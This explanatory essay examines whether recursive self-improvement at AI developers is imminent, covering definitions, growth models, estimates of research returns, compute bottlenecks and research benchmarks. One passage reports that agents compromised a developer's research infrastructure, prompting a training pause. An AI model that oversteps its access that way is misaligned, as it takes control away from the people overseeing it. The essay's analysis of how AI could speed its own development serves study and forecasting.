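# Whether recursive self-improvement at AI developers is imminent, and what evidence would show it

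## What the claim says and what would count as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are then better at making the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a practical question when the companies that build the most capable models began using them to write code, run experiments and do part of the research behind the next ones. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published internal figures on this practice in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" then spread quickly across social media, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts.

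The claim is that using AI to develop AI will soon lead to full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and trains its successor without human work. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of how models are built, because AI has taken over some parts of that work much faster than others.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turn an input into an output, and training adjusts those numbers. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train it further on smaller, selected data, on example answers, and on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful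 attempts. Developers test the model along the way and decide whether to release it, change it or start again.

Commercial developers publish little about timing and cost, but the Allen Institute for AI documents its open Olmo models in detail. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), training and evaluating the larger reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do the calculation). About nine of those days went on the stages after pretraining, which the team ran repeatedly with different settings because theory gives little guidance on which will work. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that 82% of the GPU time went on development, meaning searches for good settings, comparison experiments and failed runs, rather than the final runs. Olmo is small by commercial standards, so the number of days may not carry over to commercial models, but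 the ratio probably does. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs took 10–23% of research computing spending at three major AI companies.

Besides computing, AI R&D requires human work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's catalogue of occupations, divides this work into over sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how a single idea is developed. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrate the improvements that work into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold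 up the rest.

People contribute ideas, code and judgement about which results to trust. Chips provide the computation for training models (training compute) and for testing research ideas (experiment compute). Data comes from documents, from people who write examples and, increasingly, from models. The Olmo team, for example, used 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. AI that replaces researchers reduces that third directly and the rest only indirectly. Even if everyone on the Olmo team had worked infinitely fast, the final run would still have taken most of its 56 days unless someone had found a method that needed less computation.

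### Four measures of speed

Finding such methods is called algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Estimates that cover the whole training process are as high as a factor of ten per year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with four times the training compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Automated AI researchers could improve algorithmic efficiency without any new chips, which is why much of the debate is about algorithms.

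Two other measures, uplift and the acceleration factor, are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long, so a tenfold uplift in coding makes the whole project about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into a case of it, with human review becoming the bottleneck once Claude was producing more code.

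### Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. His definition guarantees that the machine would be better than people at design, but it leaves open how much harder each further design is than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues quote the thesis in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and reply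 to Good that machines could go on designing better machines at an ever slower pace if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short. The present-day argument also starts with less capable machines than Good's did, since it begins with models that do part of the design work under supervision.

### What people mean by RSI

The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) counts any feedback from AI into model development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy among those who use the term this way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that a kind of RSI had been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. The Foundation for American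 Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) notes that in February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that the company said had helped to engineer itself. RSI has certainly begun by this definition, but so many technologies meet it (engineers design computers on computers, for example) that the definition is of little use for predicting what comes next.

A middle definition requires AI to lead most of the work while people supervise. Epoch AI rates the automation of tasks from AL0, where no AI is used, to AL5, where AI works on its own. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic used almost the same words in September 2026 when it said that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, which is well under half. It is also unclear what reaching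 half would imply, because AI could lead more than half of the tasks while people still make the few decisions on which the rest depend. OpenAI's milestones also involve supervised AI. It reported reaching an automated "research intern" in September, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

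Favaro and Clark reserve the unqualified term for full RSI, in which an AI system can develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they write: "We are not there yet". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave the Associated Press a similar definition. OpenAI describes "full RSI" as an end point that it does not yet know how to reach safely. Musk, who uses the term more loosely, said in March that the process at his company xAI was not fully automated but might be by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. None of them holds that full RSI has begun.

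Thickstun can therefore say "for years" and Anthropic "not yet" without disagreeing about the facts. The dispute in the Associated Press report is about big creative leaps. Thickstun said that past efforts to have models train new models had brought minor improvements but no such leaps, while Aguirre thinks the companies are now much closer to them.

All three definitions depend on who does the work. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term RSI and ask whether AI systems are enough to accelerate progress with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold at a similar point, where a gain in AI research capability raises future productivity by more than the growing difficulty of the research lowers it. Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other.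 A laboratory without people might slow down as ideas ran out, and one where people still chose every project might speed up for years.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed three milestones, also quoted in Cunningham's survey, that separate automating a field from speeding it up. At "adequacy", AIs can just barely keep a field going without humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would make the field faster. An AI system that built a better successor alone, but took ten times as long as a team of humans and AIs, would meet the definition of full RSI but change very little. The alarming forecasts depend on something closer to supremacy.

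### Whose self improves

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to the word "self" by asking where the boundary of the system lies. Something has to supply the signal that marks a change as an improvement, and something has to revise that signal when it no longer helps. He cites a survey of the technical literature, Chen (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which describes every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement. Automatic checks can do this in code and mathematics, and Salvaggio attributes much of the recent gain in those fields to training on checkable answers. He argues that models cannot yet generate signals of the same quality in other areas of research. Many copies of one model also lack the variety that could restart a stalled line of work.

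A stronger form of the objection is that no single self improves, because a company makes the improvements using its staff and chips, with the model as one of its tools.

Several writers on RSI would accept that description. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process feeds back on itself, and "auto-improvement" would work as well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the improving system may include researchers, laboratories, computing infrastructure, evaluation procedures and the organisations that deploy the result.

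The claim about feedback therefore holds. If better models raise the output of the whole company, and the company uses that output to build better models, the loop exists whether or not any part of it counts as a "self". The picture of a program that rewrites itself overnight does not hold up, and neither does inferring the speed of the whole process from the model's skill at one part. Drawing the boundary this widely also creates a problem for believers, because companies have always used their own products to improve their products. On this reading, the word "recursive" proves nothing, and everything depends on how strong the feedback is.

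### The argument for a short path

Stated without a self, the argument has four premises:

1. AI models already do a large share of the work of AI research and development.
2. Their work makes AI progress faster.
3. Faster progress yields models that do still more of the work, including the parts that people do now.
4. No other input, such as chips, data, energy or human approval, stops the loop soon.

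If all four premises hold, each round of development shortens the next, and the human share of the work shrinks towards zero. Someone who expects the loop to stay bounded can accept premises 1 and 2 but reject premise 3 or 4. Favaro and Clark think the evidence currently points to an intermediate future in which AI development is largely automatic and its gains compound, but people still set directions and judge results.

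Company records, ratings of individual tasks, benchmark tests and research projects run mostly by AI all bear on premise 1. How much of the work AI appears to do depends heavily on what is measured. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, yet four months later it led only 26% of the company's model research and development. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model, nine core contributors rated the autonomy of AI in 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. Experimentation and deployment engineering came out at level 4. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms came out at level 2, and no contributor rated either above 3. OpenAI likewise found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents produced, although such a count will understate planning because it takes few words.

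Establishing premise 2 requires experiments that compare people working with and without AI, staff estimates of uplift, and above all measurements of how fast capabilities grow. Evidence of activity alone is not enough. A November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts the company's evidence into inputs (such as agent use), process, and outputs. Even among the outputs, lines of code and numbers of experiments are counts of activity, and only a capability index comes close to measuring progress itself. In September OpenAI had warned that the overall pace would probably lag behind its activity figures, and that its available compute had grown over the same period as its number of experiments. The second caveat is important because more compute would have produced more experiments anyway. The most direct evidence is METR's November estimate, cited by Salvaggio,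 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

Premise 3 is the present-day form of Good's missing step. Growth models are relevant to it, as are trends in how well successive AI models handle the parts of research that people still do. Whether the premise holds depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve attention. Favaro and Clark admit that today's training methods may never produce it, but argue that most progress is incremental: developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI models are already good at that. They add that taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become very good at narrow optimisation without improving much at anything else, and that some of the easy targets have low ceilings. For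 example, chip code that runs at 50% efficiency can at best become twice as fast. They estimate from a rough calibration that the present feedback is below the self-sustaining level but rising.

The relevant evidence for premise 4 concerns the other inputs: how much compute experiments use, how far cleverer researchers can make do with less of it, and how fast the supply of chips, power and data grows. The Olmo figures support the worry to some extent, because a process that uses four-fifths of its chip time for development could easily produce more good ideas than it has chips to test. But better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and revenue from better models buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well research labour can substitute for experiment compute was inconclusive, so the most important number in this part of the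 argument is unknown.

Human approval is also an input, and companies can withhold it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on one of those models, Astra, for a second time. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

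## Growth models: when faster research feeds on itself

Premises 3 and 4 are about how much each improvement adds to the next and how soon a shortage of something else limits progress. Economists have studied this in other industries for decades, and most models of recursive self-improvement borrow their equations. The models cannot answer these questions without data that only the AI companies hold, but they do show which numbers matter. Several popular arguments hold only if those numbers have quite specific values.

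### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole job then goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If AI can speed up half of the work, the ceiling is 2 however large s becomes, as in the case of instant coding. At 90% of the work the ceiling is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Most of the gain therefore comes late, and a company could automate a great deal of its research before its overall pace changed much.

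Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, applied this reasoning to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Todd guessed that researchers could hand over less than half their work to it, which should make them less than twice as productive unless they could switch to projects that use huge amounts of basic engineering.

The exception matters, because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work. When code becomes nearly free, researchers can choose projects that need more code and less of whatever remains scarce. A more general ceiling comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by at most

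(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one kind of task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's main calculation uses 0.61, a value from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation. At that value the ceiling with half the tasks automated is about 6 instead of 2, and with 90% automated it is over 300. Nobody has measured σ for AI research tasks, so a claim that some particular bottleneck caps progress at two or ten times is really a guess about σ.

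### The research production function

Amdahl's law describes a single moment. To follow the process over time, most authors use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the whole economy:

g = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, g is its growth rate, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding labour raises the growth rate. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate, but economists usually assume a lower value because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same amount of labour can achieve.

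With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows. If the company keeps hiring, growth in L^λ can offset the decline in A^(−β) and keep progress steady. This fairly describes recent years, when OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so L grows in proportion to A. Writing L = kA and substituting gives

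g = c · (kA)^λ · A^(−β) = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. These conditions are usually stated in terms of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better software alone, requires r > 1. Each doubling of effort then more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough AI labour to double effort again.

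In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The series reaches infinite efficiency after about 19 months, so the equation must stop applying before then. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

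The λ of 1.40 in this example is strange because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, while the usual worry is that researchers get in each other's way. With r unchanged, the 17 months become about 23 if λ is 1, and 44 if λ is 0.5. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the gap between λ and β determines how fast, and r gets much more attention in published debate.

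### What the estimates of r show

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for several kinds of software. Its best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Later papers applied similar methods to AI, including *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Some of the ranges below are 90% intervals, some are 95% intervals, and Eth and Davidson's is a spread across domains.

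| Source | What it measures | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning | | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming | | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
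| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include 1. The estimate for language models is above 1, while the central estimate for the domain with the best data is below 1. *GATE* uses a default of 1.25, with about an order of magnitude of uncertainty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds that the returns may be high enough for explosive growth but that the evidence is inconclusive. That conclusion still seems right, because the newer estimates have not narrowed the range much.

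The problems lie more in the data than in the statistics. Estimating r requires the growth rates of both research inputs and outputs. For language models, Ho and Whitfill measured inputs by counting published papers on language processing, which leaves out computer vision work later used in language models. They also tried measuring inputs by OpenAI's staff and computing budget, and their figures for this method imply an r of about 0.96, roughly half their first estimate. This method ignores ideas that OpenAI took from elsewhere. If research outside the companies grew more slowly, including it would lower measured input growth and so raise r.

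Several estimates come from dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of inputs. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that this shortcut overstates the returns, probably by a lot for chess. Tadepalli uses the same shortcut, so a central value of 1.07 is weak evidence that r exceeds 1.

A more serious difficulty is that software improved while training compute was growing fast, and some methods improve efficiency only in large models. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without certain innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. Dividing that smaller gain by the growth in staff would put r near 0.1. That estimate is too low for a company that already owns an enormous stock of chips, because methods that work at its present scale would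 still work. But the higher estimates include gains that occurred only because companies kept adding chips, and an explosion on a fixed stock could not rely on those.

There are also reasons to think r might be higher. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. Most of these estimates also count researchers without accounting for their ability, though one exceptional researcher may do what no number of mediocre ones can.

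### A condition on efficiency and a condition on capability

The derivation above assumes that full automation has already happened and that a better AI researcher is equivalent to more AI researchers. Tadepalli rejects this equivalence because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency determines how much AI labour a chip supplies, and capability determines which tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes plentiful, but the tasks that people still do limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits its speed.

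The efficiency condition is r > 1, applied to the cost of running models. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work, based on the curve that the lengths of METR's test tasks follow. If 46% of the growth in horizons is attributed to software, the capability return is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency and capability conditions both held in 49% of 200,000 simulations.

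Tadepalli does not present 49% as the probability of an explosion, and it would be a poor estimate. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the main reason others doubt that an explosion can happen. It also assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, although METR's tasks have clear goals and much research does not. The model could also understate the chance of an explosion, because it treats research taste beyond the best humans as only a gain in efficiency and so could miss the route that some forecasters find most likely. Its more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else combined.

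### Whether experiments run short of chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the production function replaces labour L with research effort F, which combines labour with experiment compute K. The result depends heavily on how labour and compute combine.

In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares, F = √(K × L). A hundred times the labour with the same compute gives ten times the effort. Returns diminish, but there is no ceiling. A CES function (the initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution) allows other assumptions:

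F = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ measures how well labour substitutes for compute. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 2/3, ρ is −½. If K and L both equal 1, F is also 1. If L then grows without limit while K stays at 1, the labour term shrinks to zero and F approaches (½)^(−2) = 4.

| Labour multiplied by | Effort, Cobb-Douglas | Effort, CES with σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
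| 4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 |
| no limit | no limit | 4 |

The two columns are close for modest amounts of extra labour, so it will be hard to distinguish them using experience with today's AI tools. They diverge at the amounts of labour that full automation would supply.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived what each case implies. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition r > 1 still applies. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling and no explosion follows, except in the unlikely case that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at about a third, so r would have to exceed 3 when σ is exactly 1. None of their central estimates of r is that high, and only the very top of their range for language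 models is.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if a company buys much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and labour are good substitutes. They got σ = 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. They then repeated the estimate assuming that research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so that experiments become more expensive as those runs grow. This gave σ = −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

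Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation in the second estimate, and the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. They say this version could be badly wrong. The first estimate avoids that circularity but depends on the same assumed ratio and on wage data partly pieced together from job postings.

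In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) offers a different kind of evidence for the bottleneck, finding that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This fits Gundlach's results. But the evidence describes how people found those algorithms, so it does not show how much compute a better researcher could save.

The field's history is evidence against the claim that raw compute strictly limits research progress. Since 2012, experiment compute has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude and the research workforce by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly worthless long ago, yet companies still pay heavily for both. This doesn't rule out a limit set by the need for large experiments, because the largest training runs grew too, and the number of near-frontier experiments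 a company could run may hardly have changed.

In another reply, Chan and colleagues note that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. It would then be odd for faster thinking to stop helping at exactly the current staff's speed. It would be less odd if companies hire people and buy chips until neither sits idle, as they generally do, because they are then close to the point where more of one input alone stops helping. Still, the thought experiment makes a ceiling of 1.5 or 2 hard to believe.

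Better researchers might also need fewer chips, because they could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing runs sooner, or learn to use small models to predict how large ones will behave. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, learning as much from experiments a thousandth of the size has the same effect as running a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed gain of this kind only raises the ceiling, but the ceiling would keep rising if AI kept getting better at extrapolation. Making all training more efficient doesn't help in the same way, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs by the same factor.

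The ceiling on the speed-up can be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculates that with ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to σ = 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30 times. Moving σ from 0.67 to 0.83 raises the ceiling from 4 to about 30, and no existing measurement can distinguish the two values. At 30 times the present pace, a year's worth of software progress would take 12 days. Progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find, but even a bounded process could produce several years' worth of progress before it faded.

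### How much faster researchers must be to double progress

These equations can also be used to work backwards from the progress made to how much AI must have sped up the researchers. Cotra (2026) does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starting from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

Capabilities depend on effective compute, which is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three from software, so software must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

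Software progress needs experiments as well as labour, so under the square-root rule above, tripling it with no extra experiment compute takes nine times the labour (3²). Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9 times the labour. The uplift must also keep growing to hold the new pace, because faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Cotra arrives at an uplift of roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff report about twelvefold. A tenfold uplift here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, which helps much more than having ten times the staff.

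If labour is only one of several inputs, doubling progress requires much more than doubling labour. How much more is uncertain, because each step of the argument rests on an assumption that could easily be wrong.

The equal split between software and compute is the safest of these assumptions. If software used to supply a share s of progress, doubling the overall rate requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. Tadepalli's 46% gives 3.2 times, which takes about ten times the labour under the square-root rule. The range around that figure, from 31% to 71%, gives 18 to 6 times the labour. If compute growth also rose by half, then with an equal split software would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast, which takes about six times the labour.

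The square-root rule is shakier. Here is the labour needed to triple software progress under the alternatives already discussed:

| How labour and compute combine | Labour needed |
|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ = 2.58, equal shares) | 6 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal shares (Cotra's rule) | 9 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour's share one third | 27 times |
| CES with σ = 2/3, equal shares | 42 times |

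In the last row the ceiling on effort is 4, so even unlimited labour could not make software progress five times as fast.

The correction for easy ideas may be much larger than Cotra's round number suggests. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, as Ho and Whitfill assume, and ideas get harder in proportion to it (β = 1). After six months at three times the old rate, efficiency is three times as high as it would otherwise have been. Keeping up that pace then takes three times the effort, which requires nine times the labour. Multiplied by the original ninefold increase, that makes 81 times the labour in all. If software improves at only twice the old rate, the same calculation gives about 12. The staff's reports therefore match the bottom of the chain's range. This gives some support to the lower speed-up, but almost any report between 5 and 100 would have matched some reasonable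 version of the assumptions.

Running the chain forwards shows why large gains for researchers can coexist with unremarkable overall progress. Todd, writing in the spring, cited an estimate that AI had raised labour productivity at Anthropic 1.6-fold and put the effect on overall progress at about 1.2-fold. Under Cotra's rules, the same productivity gain speeds up progress 1.1-fold. The fourfold uplift that staff reported at the time would speed it up 1.5-fold, which is consistent with Anthropic's own view that the overall effect was less than twofold.

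### A jump, a faster rate and an acceleration

Three different processes can produce a measured doubling, and they diverge only afterwards, so the doubling alone is not enough to tell whether progress is feeding on itself.

In the mildest case, AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops getting better at research. Under the assumptions used above (efficiency that normally triples each year, β = 1, the square-root rule, and steady growth in staff and chips), software progress jumps to about 3.2 times its old rate on the first day. But the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the company does, so the rate falls to 30% above the old one after a year and 8% above it after two. The company ends up permanently about a year ahead of where it would have been, progressing at its old rate.

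Such a jump could still be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ. On the same assumptions, a thousandfold increase in labour would put software about three years ahead without further feedback. Davidson and Houlden, who model both the initial jump and the feedback after full automation, guess there is a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

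A lasting faster rate needs uplift that keeps growing. This happens if better software continues to raise research effort, but by too little for growth to sustain itself. Suppose the AI labour provided by a 1% rise in software efficiency eventually raises efficiency by a further f%. If the old growth rate was g₀, the new rate g satisfies g = g₀ + f·g, so g = g₀/(1 − f). With f at 0.5, software improves twice as fast for as long as staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates. With f at two thirds, it improves three times as fast, which is what Cotra's equal split requires for overall progress to double. AI progress can therefore double permanently with feedback well below the explosive level, though this growth would fade if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

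When f exceeds 1, the formula has no steady solution. Each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with fixed staff and chips. The short-path argument depends on this self-feeding acceleration, but it may not last, because f can change. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part accounts for most of the cost and the spurt ends.

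Their calibration gives a rough value for f. They set r at 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If the fourfold uplift that staff reported is taken at face value, research effort rose by about 9% per point, which puts f near 0.6. But the staff were describing their own work, not the output of the whole research process, so the square-root rule would cut f to about 0.3.

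Both values are below 1, but the average since early 2025 is a poor guide to the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising. The growth rate is also very sensitive to f near the threshold. Raising f from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the eventual growth rate, from 2.5 to 5 times the old rate, and raising it to 0.9 brings it to 10 times the old rate. Progress could become extremely fast while still depending on new chips and people, and for a year or two it would look much like an explosion.

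## Benchmark tests of models on AI research tasks

Whether the feedback becomes self-sustaining depends on how much of the research AI can do and how fast that share grows. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are the most repeatable way to measure this, because testers can give the same tasks to every new model and to people.

### What a research test consists of

A test of research skill has a fixed goal, a scoring rule, a budget of time and compute, and a human baseline. An early example is METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), which has seven tasks in machine learning engineering. One task is to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) without changing the result. The original script scores 0, and a strong solution that METR prepared in advance scores 1. For the baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours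 each.

Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried ideas much faster than the experts did but improved less with extra time.

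METR later made RE-Bench part of a larger suite, which its *Progress Report* (2026) described as "nearly saturated". A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too high to distinguish them. The best models now succeed at least half the time on tasks that take people longer than eight hours, so they should match the experts' eight-hour results on most tasks of this kind. METR has also begun using such tasks to compare people working with different models. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 sped up a fine-tuning script as much in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight.

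A model can score well on a test like this without being able to choose a worthwhile problem, decide what counts as success or check that progress is possible, because whoever wrote the task has already done these things. The test also provides the chips, which are often not readily available inside a company.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to compare models from different years on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings. Each model then attempts every task six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it may produce. Reviewers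 check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which is the same as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

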